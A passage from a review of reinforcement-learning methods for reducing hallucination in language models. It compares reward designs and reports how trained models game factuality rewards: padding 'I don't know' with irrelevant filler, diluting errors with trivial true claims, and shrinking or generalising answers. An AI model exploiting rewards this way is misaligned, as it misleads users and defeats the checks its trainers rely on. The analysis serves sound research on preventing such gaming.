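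On Factory-Hard, the most difficult prompts, the main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per response and its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%. The model had no search tool and had learned few new facts, so it must have either recalled facts it previously left out or switched to safer statements. Its win rate there was 47.1%, the only one of the six below 50%, which suggests that safer statements account for part of the gain.

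An example in the paper shows both kinds of change. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the base model gave a long list of invented details and described the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as a psychiatrist who had worked there. The trained model left this out and added the hospital's street address, which the base model had omitted. But it also wrote that the hospital had adapted to the city's needs and to medical progress, which is true of almost any old hospital.

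### Padding an admission of ignorance

Amatya and colleagues repeated Chen and colleagues' GRPO training with about a tenth of the steps, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on AlpacaFact prompts, while the number of supported claims fell slightly on both. The training was too short to show whether the published gains hold, but the responses and their scores show which behaviour the reward favours.

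One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model said that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. Its score for F/(T + 1) was 0.93. Other responses moved to a different subject with a similar name:

| Biography requested | What the model wrote about | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shaolin, a humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
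| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of the two names | 0.75 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | The soprano Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

A plain statement that the model does not know the person contains no claims to check, so its F/(T + 1) is 0. The padding therefore earned almost all the reward. These responses come from a run without the relevance term, but with μ at 0.1, that term could have added at most 0.1 to the reward for a plain refusal, far too little to make refusing the better choice. When Amatya and colleagues trained again with the full reward, the results were much the same.

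The researchers call supported but irrelevant claims filler, and found it in 36% of the trained model's biographies. The average reward rose with the amount of filler, which shows an incentive to add it, but filler did not increase in this short run. The base model's biographies contained about 1.4 such claims on average and the trained model's about 1.1. The true figures may be lower, because the language model that labelled claims as irrelevant was often too strict. When two of the researchers checked its "irrelevant" labels, they agreed with only 55% of them, counting only the claims on which the two had reached the same verdict.

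### Diluting errors in medical answers

Some training adds a penalty for errors to a reward for something else. The Baichuan-M3 Team (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, describes this problem in a medical model. Its main reward, the task reward, measures how well an answer meets a list of weighted criteria. Once an earlier version satisfied the common criteria, it tried to gain further points with rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucination. A simple remedy would be to subtract a penalty proportional to

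number of false or unsupported claims ÷ total number of claims

The report identifies two ways to exploit this penalty. A model can shorten its answers to avoid mistakes, or it can add correct statements of little value to lower its error rate. For example, an answer with four errors among 20 claims has an error rate of 20%. Adding 20 correct statements about drinking water and consulting a doctor would halve that rate without fixing any of the errors.

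To counter dilution, the team changed how the penalty counts claims. A program converts each claim into a vector that represents its meaning, groups claims whose vectors are close, and keeps one from each group, so a paraphrase doesn't count as another claim. Each remaining claim gets a weight, and the penalty is the total weight of the refuted or uncertain claims divided by the total weight of all claims.

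The grouping should stop repetition, but the weights look like a weaker defence against trivial claims. A claim's weight is its greatest similarity to any sentence in the response, whatever the question. A trivial claim that has its own sentence would match it closely and get a high weight, so the reward for meeting the medical criteria has to discourage such filler.

To discourage excessive caution, the team multiplied the penalty by a factor that depends on the task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. The factor is close to 0 when the task reward is below 0.75, passes 0.5 at 0.85 and is close to 1 above 0.95. The model can therefore learn to give good answers before errors reduce its reward much.

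Under this formula, an answer with many errors can lose total reward when its task reward rises. Suppose the weighted error rate is 20%. An answer with a task reward of 0.80 has a total of 0.785, because the factor is only 0.08. If the task reward rises to 0.90 and the error rate stays the same, the factor rises to 0.92 and the total falls to 0.715. By this calculation, the total can fall this way once the error rate exceeds 8%. The finished model's average error rate is below that, but individual responses may exceed it.

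Verification also had to be fast. A small model extracted the claims, and a program stored each verdict and reused it when a later response made the same claim, even in different words. Eventually about 80% of claims matched a stored verdict, which cut searches by about 85%. The team acknowledges that the matching can treat claims with slightly different drug doses as the same, which is a serious weakness in a medical checker.

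| | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the factuality reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

HealthBench tests medical answers against criteria that resemble those used in training. The factuality reward roughly halved both error rates and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. In a separate comparison that started from an intermediate version of the model, a fixed penalty reduced errors by a similar amount but severely lowered the score, so the variable factor seems to limit caution.

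The evidence against dilution is weaker. The team reports error rates but not the number of claims per answer, and dilution lowers error rates. Counts of false claims before and after training would show how much of the improvement came from correcting errors.

### Exploits and counter-measures

A single statement can combine several of these exploits. A correct but general remark about gardening is irrelevant in a biography of Diego Suarez, and it would also make any errors a smaller share of the claims.

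| Exploit | What the model does | Signal it fools | Counter-measures tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness | States only the claims it is surest of | Precision | A reward for the number of claims, which raised recall and lowered precision; RLFH's informativeness reward, which preserved detail better in Llama than in Qwen; a penalty based on information density |
| Generality | Replaces specific facts with safe, broad statements | Precision and the number of supported claims | RLFH's informativeness ratings; a comparison with the base model's answer |
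| Irrelevance | Adds true facts about a different subject | Precision and the number of supported claims | A comparison with the base model's answer, which raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% |
| Dilution | Surrounds its errors with correct statements of little value | The share of claims that are wrong | Grouping of similar claims and weighting of the rest, with error rates halved but no claim counts reported |

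## Can a different reward keep the detail?

Most of the rewards described so far give partial credit, so a response with four false claims out of forty still earns about 90% of the factuality reward. Chen and colleagues removed partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 0 if the retrieved documents contradict anything in the response, and 1 otherwise.

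### Binary RAR: one point or none

Training works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 selects prompts that call for facts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a program searches Google using the answer stored in the collection and saves up to ten web pages. Prompts with fewer than three pages drop out.
2. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt.
3. For each response, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
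4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the response and the passages together, looks for contradictions and returns 0 or 1.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

Under the verifier's instructions, an omission is not an error, and a claim the passages don't mention counts as correct. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the full point. The verifier checks the whole response in one pass, which makes it two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

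The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence does not support. For short answers, it is the share of questions answered wrongly when the prompt allows "I don't know". The AlpacaEval score is a win rate on open-ended requests, adjusted for length.

| Training | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
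|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most factual response | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on factuality pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The judge rated each response from 0 to 10, and training on its ratings made long answers less accurate. Chen and colleagues illustrate why with one response, whose rating rose by only 0.1 when they corrected its false statement.

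The VeriScore reward reduced hallucinations in long answers nearly as much as Binary RAR did, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The trained model wrote more general, superficial answers. The reward seems to have lacked the relevance term from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In that paper, a similar reward also lowered the win rate, and adding the relevance term restored it. The comparison may therefore overstate Binary RAR's advantage.

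On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about three quarters fewer wrong claims. This is the best evidence that a reward can improve accuracy without losing correct information. However, the starting model made more than twice as many wrong claims as correct ones, so it had more errors to remove and less correct detail to lose than a model that is right nine times in ten.

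On short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and 27.5% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. As a share of all PopQA questions, right answers fell from about 20% to 18% and wrong answers from 71% to 27%. When the prompt required a guess, the model's accuracy on both sets was the same as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

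Chen and colleagues also tried three other rewards, and all three lowered the AlpacaEval score:

- A version of VeriScore that gave 1 to responses above 0.5 and 0 to the rest remained sensitive to style.
- A reward for the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict led to correct statements of little relevance.
- With a rating from 0 to 10 in place of the verdict of 0 or 1, the policy learned the styles that the verifier favoured.

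They conclude that the reward has to be all-or-nothing and has to apply to the response as a whole.

### What the reward preserves, and why answers can still shrink

Chen and colleagues added a theorem to the version of their paper they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. According to the theorem, Binary RAR makes responses with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free ones. This is because every error-free response has a reward of 1, and the exact solution to the training objective preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards. For example, if one error-free biography was three times as likely as another before training, it would still be three times as likely afterwards.

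The theorem alone does not explain why Binary RAR did better than the VeriScore reward. If checking were perfect, a precision reward would also give all error-free responses a score of 1 and preserve their relative probabilities. In practice, VeriScore counts unconfirmed claims as wrong, so it gives different scores to responses that are equally true.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out how β affects the result. If a share A of the starting model's responses is error-free, the share after ideal training is

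A · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A · exp(1/β) )

Reaching 90% requires a β of 0.23 if A is 10%, and 0.45 if A is 50%. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with every faulty response removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, which makes the ideal policy nearly identical to the filtered model.

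Even the filtered model's answers can be much shorter than the starting model's. Suppose 80% of the starting model's answers are long and 20% are short, and that 20% of the long answers and 90% of the short ones have no errors.

| | Share of all answers before training | Share that is long or short and error-free | Share of answers from the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 16% | 47% |
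| Short | 20% | 18% | 53% |

Short answers rise from 20% to 53% of the total. No error-free long answer becomes less likely relative to any error-free short one, so the theorem holds exactly. Long answers become rarer because more of them contained errors.

This effect grows with the number of claims. If every claim had an independent 95% chance of being correct, a response with 5 claims would be error-free 77% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time, though both would have an expected precision of 95%. Adding a claim that the model is surer of than the rest raises the expected score under a precision reward, but under Binary RAR any added claim that the evidence might contradict lowers it. On its own, the all-or-nothing reward therefore favours short responses more strongly than a precision reward does, so something else has to keep responses from becoming too short.

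The KL penalty is meant to preserve detail. When Chen and colleagues varied its weight, β, a value of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses with few hallucinations and a lower AlpacaEval score, while 0.003 prevented this collapse. They do not name the model used in this test. In the main runs, Qwen3-8B was trained with 0.001 without collapsing and Qwen3-4B with 0.003, so the safe value probably differs between models. The 2026 version's lay summary says that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers", which is too strong given the collapse at 0.001.

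Dymetman offers an explanation of why a weak penalty can lead to collapse even though, under the theorem, valid outputs should keep their relative proportions. The theorem applies to the best of all possible policies, which a real network may be unable to represent. If so, training with a small β favors any gain in the share of valid outputs, however much variety is lost, and the easiest way to be nearly always valid is to repeat a few safe outputs.

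A toy model illustrates the problem. It writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if the first and last tokens match, as in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model sees only the middle token when it chooses the last one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model, which would give about half its probability to the six valid sequences that use two different tokens. Training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token when β was 0.2, and on just one of them when β was 0.1. At a very small β, training could collapse even when the model was able to represent the filtered model.

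Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a proof about language models. But it fits the collapse that Chen and colleagues saw, since a short, safe reply is easier to learn than a range of long, accurate ones.

### Paying for what an answer should contain

Binary RAR never penalises an omission. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, reward the model for including what the question calls for. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a checklist for every question, with required and optional points, and a third model merges the two lists into one of at most 25 points. A judge then marks each point as covered or missing. The coverage score C is

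C = 0.8 × (required points covered ÷ all required points), if any required point is missing

C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered ÷ all optional points), if none is missing

A response that covers 8 of 10 required points and all 5 optional ones scores 0.64, while one that covers all 10 required points and 2 optional ones scores 0.88. True but peripheral facts don't raise the score unless they are on the list.

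The judge also splits the response into sentences. The grounding score G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 if any is unsupported or contradicted. If the prompt includes a document, support must come from that document, and the judge is instructed to mark a factual sentence as unsupported if no clear excerpt backs it. If there is no document, the judge may use its own knowledge.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 with five rewards:

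| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding and general detail | G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 P |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.5 G + 0.5 C |
| Mixed | 0.5 G + 0.4 C + 0.1 P |
| Checklist only | C |

The reward for grounding and general detail adapts the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, replacing precision with all-or-nothing grounding. F is the number of supported sentences, and P is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the starting model.

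The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. "Fully grounded" is the share of responses for which G is 1. That column and the next two are averages over four sets of factual prompts. The last two columns measure other abilities. CL-bench scores tasks by checklist, and the creative-writing column is a win rate against a fixed opponent.

| Reward | Fully grounded | Coverage | Claims | CL-bench | Creative writing |
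|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Grounding and general detail | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Grounding and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

The grounding reward nearly doubled the share of fully grounded responses, but coverage fell by more than a quarter and the creative-writing win rate by almost half. The checklist reward produced the highest coverage, CL-bench score and win rate, but the fewest grounded responses. Its high win rate may be partly due to judges' preference for long, detailed text. Wang and colleagues recommend the mixed reward, which beat the starting model on every measure but lost most of the grounding reward's gain in grounded responses.

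The averages may overstate the loss of coverage. In one of the four sets, the model has to write biographies from memory. Untrained Qwen3-4B scored about 0.39 for coverage on that set, and all five trained versions scored about 0.04, including the one trained on coverage alone. Because the drop was the same for opposite rewards, it looks more like a difference in testing than an effect of training. Without that set, average coverage was 0.48 before training, 0.43 with the grounding reward, 0.55 with general detail added, 0.65 with the mixed reward and 0.71 with the checklist alone. The rewards still rank in the same order, but the loss under the grounding reward shrinks from 12.5 points to 5, and the reward for general detail now improves coverage, although Wang and colleagues argue that such rewards do little for it.

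The second model showed a similar but more extreme pattern. With either of the rewards that lacked a checklist, about half its responses were fully grounded, up from 21%, but coverage fell from 0.36 to about 0.2 and it made fewer than half as many claims. In early runs with the grounding reward, responses shrank sharply within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for answers too short to judge, and the published figures come from runs with that penalty. The exact numbers for this model are unreliable, because the paper's averages do not always match its results for the separate test sets, and the results for the two rewards without a checklist appear to have been swapped.

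### Two all-or-nothing rewards, two outcomes

Binary RAR and the grounding reward are both all-or-nothing, and both research groups trained Qwen3-4B. With Binary RAR, its AlpacaEval score went from 41.7 to 43.0, and its score on ArenaHard, another test of open-ended requests, from 12.6 to 12.5. With the grounding reward, its win rate in creative writing halved. The choice of model therefore cannot explain the disagreement, but the studies differ in several other ways:

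| | Binary RAR | Grounding reward |
|---|---|---|
| What loses the point | A contradiction with retrieved passages | Any factual sentence that is unsupported or contradicted |
| KL penalty for Qwen3-4B | β = 0.003 | No weight listed among the settings |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| Training prompts | Factual chatbot prompts with saved web pages | 2,000 prompts with a document, 2,000 chatbot prompts without |
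| Checks for side effects | Correct claims in biographies and ten general tests | Checklist coverage, CL-bench and creative writing |

Avoiding contradicted claims is much easier than having support for every claim. In VeriScore's human study, search results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted under 3%. If a response made ten independent claims at those rates, it would have a 75% chance of containing no contradicted claim and about a 0.25% chance of having all ten supported. A model trained to avoid contradictions can therefore include a good deal of detail, but one trained to have support for everything gains a lot by cutting claims. The actual gap between the two studies is probably smaller, because half of Wang and colleagues' prompts let the judge fall back on its own knowledge.

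A reward that ignores unsupported claims could instead teach a model to invent things nobody has written about. Chen and colleagues' results show little sign of this, since their evaluation counted unsupported claims as hallucinations and the hallucination rate still fell.

The KL penalty is the other strong candidate for what keeps the detail. Chen and colleagues found that Binary RAR can also produce short, empty answers when the penalty is too weak, similar to what Wang and colleagues saw in their early runs. Chen and colleagues' early-stopping rule also partly selected for models that had kept their abilities.

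Differences in measurement may also explain some of the disagreement. Biographies can still average 8.6 correct claims while omitting what their subjects are best known for, and a checklist would reveal that omission where a count of claims would not. Chen and colleagues did not score coverage against a checklist or report creative writing separately. Wang and colleagues report the number of factual claims but not how many were correct.

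Neither study trains the same model on both definitions of an error with everything else fixed, so it is unclear whether the damage in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from requiring claims to be supported, from weaker restraint on the policy, or from both. The results do show that all-or-nothing scoring is not enough to protect detail.

### Asking only for what the model knows

A checklist written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini may include facts that a model with 4 billion parameters has never learned. Unless the prompt supplies a document, the model can cover those points only by guessing. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids this with a method called KLCF, which builds the checklist from the model's own knowledge:

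1. The base model, before any factuality training, answers each question eight times.
2. A smaller model extracts the claims, and a verifier compares them with Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims become the checklist, after a filter removes duplicates and unimportant items.
4. The supported and refuted claims together train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

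During reinforcement learning, the reward combines three scores. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the response states correctly. Precision is the same share, but excluding facts that the response omits. Truthfulness is the small model's average estimate over all the claims in the response, including those not on the checklist. Suppose a checklist has 20 facts, and a response gets 12 right, contradicts 3 and omits 5. Its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 0.80. If its truthfulness is 0.70, the preferred weights of ¼, ¼ and ½ give a total of 0.70. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting, and penalise excessive length.

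Changing the weights shows the trade-off. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B, trained from the base model. The recall and precision columns are from LongWiki, where an external checker, not the training reward, scored the answers.

| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | FActScore on biographies | Recall at K = 32 | Precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
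| No training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 55.7% | 69.5% | 49.0% | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 69.5% | 43.4% | 67.9% | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% | 15.3% |

When its reward included recall, KLCF could raise precision on LongWiki by about 12 points without lowering recall. Removing the recall term raised precision further, but recall fell by about 25 points and the model lost most of its wins. KLCF therefore improved the balance between precision and recall, but its most precise version still gave the least detail.

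The row with no weight on truthfulness differs from Wang and colleagues' result for a checklist alone. Their checklist reward cut the share of fully grounded responses by more than half, while the KLCF checklist barely changed precision. One likely reason is that the KLCF checklist contains only facts the model has already produced, so the model can cover them without inventing anything. KLCF's checklist score also penalises contradictions, and the two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

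The win rates should be discounted somewhat. KLCF was compared with the base model, which had ten examples in its prompt but no training as an assistant, and the judge ranked responses partly on how comprehensive they were. A fairer test started from the assistant version, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. KLCF raised that model's recall on LongWiki from 54.8% to 70.8%, its precision from 54.8% to 58.0% and its FActScore from 61.1% to 65.0%. Most of the benefit was extra information, with a modest gain in accuracy.

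KLCF needs no searches during training. Computing its reward took about 2 seconds per response, less than a fifth of the time VeriScore took with its steps run in parallel. Preparing the checklists and training the small model took another 20 hours beforehand. The method's main limit is that it depends on the base model. It cannot teach new facts, and a fact that the base model learned but did not mention in eight attempts is left off the checklist. The small model may also rate a false claim as true if both models learned the same error. Training the small model on claims checked against Wikipedia reduces that risk for similar claims.

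### Thinking freely and answering selectively

KLCF applies its factuality reward only to the final response. *Only Say What You Know* instead trains a reasoning model to label its own reasoning, so that it can consider doubtful facts without including them in the answer. The method, calibration-aware generation, uses imitation instead of a reward:

1. The model answers about 5,000 questions, with written reasoning before each answer.
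2. VeriScore computes the share of supported claims in each reasoning step, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable according to a threshold.
3. GPT-5 edits the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps and adds nothing new.
4. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer.

Smaller models then go through a second stage, in which they write their own responses and a larger model trained the same way guides them token by token.

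In a check of 1,000 answers, the editing raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the edited answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer. Training on this data therefore teaches the model to select from what it would have said anyway, which avoids the danger of imitating unfamiliar facts.

The paper compares this method with its own runs of Binary RAR and a VeriScore reward. The scores are F1@K, which combines precision and recall, averaged over five sets of long-form prompts. The scores for the two smaller Qwen models include the second stage.

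| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

These runs do not reproduce Chen and colleagues' large gains for Qwen3-8B. In their results, the model went from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6, which would raise F1@K on biographies from 0.35 to 0.51 if K were 20. In the new runs, its biography score rose from 39.9 to 40.1. Binary RAR also has no clear advantage over the VeriScore reward for any of the four models. This does not refute the original result, because rival methods often get less tuning and the prompts and length of training may have differed. But the evidence for Binary RAR's advantage still comes mainly from the group that proposed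 it.

Calibration-aware generation made the Qwen models' final answers 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%. In the paper's experiment, randomly changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, which suggests that the labels control what the model includes.

A response can score higher on F1@K while containing fewer correct claims. With K at 20, a response with 20 correct claims out of 30 scores 0.80, and one with 18 correct out of 19 scores 0.92. Many readers would accept losing two correct claims to avoid nine incorrect ones, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reader needs.

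### Letting the user set the balance

These methods all fix the balance between accuracy and detail during training, but a doctor checking a dose and a novelist looking for period detail would probably want different balances. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose prompt can specify what share of its claims must be correct.

The training data came from biographies of 450 people written by Mistral-7B. GPT-4 split each biography into facts, and Mistral estimated the probability that each one was true. A program then removed the least certain facts until the share of correct ones, according to FActScore, reached a target between 10% and 100%. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Supervised fine-tuning then trained Mistral to produce the version that matched the target in the prompt.

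On 183 other people, the share of biographies that met the target was:

| Target | No target in the prompt | Target in the prompt, no training | Target in the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for greater accuracy did not help. Training helped, especially at the strictest setting, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed every target in the table. Gong and colleagues report that the trained model also gives more information at a given level of accuracy. That result is hard to interpret because they define informativeness as supported facts relative to length in one place and as the total number of facts, right or wrong, in another.

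The control also doesn't separate the accuracy targets well. At the 100% setting, 23.6% of biographies had no errors, so at least that share also met the 80% target, compared with 18.7% of those written at the 80% setting. A user who wanted at least 80% of the claims to be correct would therefore have done better to choose the 100% setting.

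## Can a model be rewarded for saying "I don't know"?

A model writing a biography can choose which facts to include, but when a question has one short answer, its only honest choices are to answer or to decline. Song and colleagues found that right-or-wrong rewards nearly eliminate declining. To restore it, the reward has to assign a value to declining, and that value determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

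### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and an error costs c. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is more than the 0 for declining only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 0 the threshold is zero, so any guess beats declining. With c = 1 the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, with c = 3 more than 75%, and with c = 9 more than 90%.

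The threshold depends only on where the reward for declining falls between the rewards for an error and a correct answer. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for an error also give a threshold of 75%, because 0.75 is three quarters of the way from 0 to 1.

This rule describes the best possible policy. A real model will follow it only if it can tell which of its answers are more likely to be correct and if training leads it to that policy.

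### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because the tests that developers use to compare them set c to zero. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and under its criteria "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

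OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on short factual questions shows how much the scoring matters. The first three rows of the table give OpenAI's figures, as reported in Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026). The other rows apply different penalties to those figures.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
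| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The guessing model has higher accuracy but scores much lower under either penalty. Both models would have scored higher under a penalty if they had declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, this formula gives a penalty of 3, although their 2025 preprint lists it as 2. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want established tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to adopt this change, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

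*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on four commercial models. Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with and without a safeguard, which had the model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised all four scores.

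Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt included the penalty for errors, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, so they must have overestimated their own accuracy.

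Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, and that sorting answers into correct, wrong or declined leaves out hedged ones.

A further objection is that some errors do not come from guessing. Hu and colleagues asked models 500 everyday questions in which a tempting cue points to the wrong choice. One such question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, although the questions required no obscure facts. If a model is sure of a wrong answer, a penalty for errors gives it no reason to decline. However, Hu and colleagues did not measure confidence or offer the option of declining.

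### Early attempts to teach refusal

Penalties in a test affect a model only indirectly, by influencing which models developers release. Training can apply penalties directly, and two projects from 2024 did something close to this. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled an assistant's answers to trivia questions to find which questions it could answer, and used "I don't know" as the correct response to the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on this data taught the assistant to decline questions, including some it could answer. Training on preferences between responses reduced that problem.

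*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). This method also uses a model's own answers to estimate what it knows, then trains a reward model to favour refusals on questions beyond that knowledge. The paper tested it mainly on arithmetic and other mathematical questions.

Both methods depend on a record of which questions the model could answer correctly when the researchers sampled from it. Training changes the model, so the record gradually goes out of date.

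### TruthRL: three values instead of two

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids needing that record by scoring each new response during training. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so answering earns more on average than declining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

GRPO compares responses to the same question, so a middle reward of 0 for declining, between −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for a correct one, matters most when the model cannot find the right answer. Suppose one response in a group declines and another is wrong. A two-valued reward gives both −1, so the policy learns nothing from them. A three-valued reward scores declining above the group's average, so declining becomes more likely. If a third response is correct, the average rises to 0 and declining is neither encouraged nor discouraged. With two correct responses,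 the average is above 0 and declining becomes less likely.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. They ran every method with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. One of the comparison methods was R-Tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target if none was correct.

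The table gives averages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

| Method | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32 / 53 / 15 | 38 / 54 / 8 |
| SFT on correct answers | 25 / 75 / 0 | 41 / 59 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 20 / 34 / 47 | 40 / 49 / 11 |
| RLKF | 25 / 35 / 40 | 37 / 35 / 28 |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 37 / 63 / 0 | 52 / 48 / 0 |
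| TruthRL | 31 / 21 / 49 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

When given no documents, TruthRL and R-Tuning declined to answer about equally often, but TruthRL gave about 50% more correct answers. TruthRL was therefore better at answering questions, at choosing which ones to decline, or at both.

The fairest way to measure the effect of declining is to compare TruthRL with the same training under a two-valued reward. Without documents, TruthRL gave about 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones per hundred questions. With documents, it gave 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones. In both cases, well under half of the answers it withheld would have been right, so declining was worthwhile if a model should answer only when it has at least a 50% chance of being right.

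Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more right answers. Without documents, its right answers fell from 23% to 19%, and its wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%. Larger models also improved. When Llama-3.3-70B was tested with documents, its wrong answers fell from 29% to 21%.

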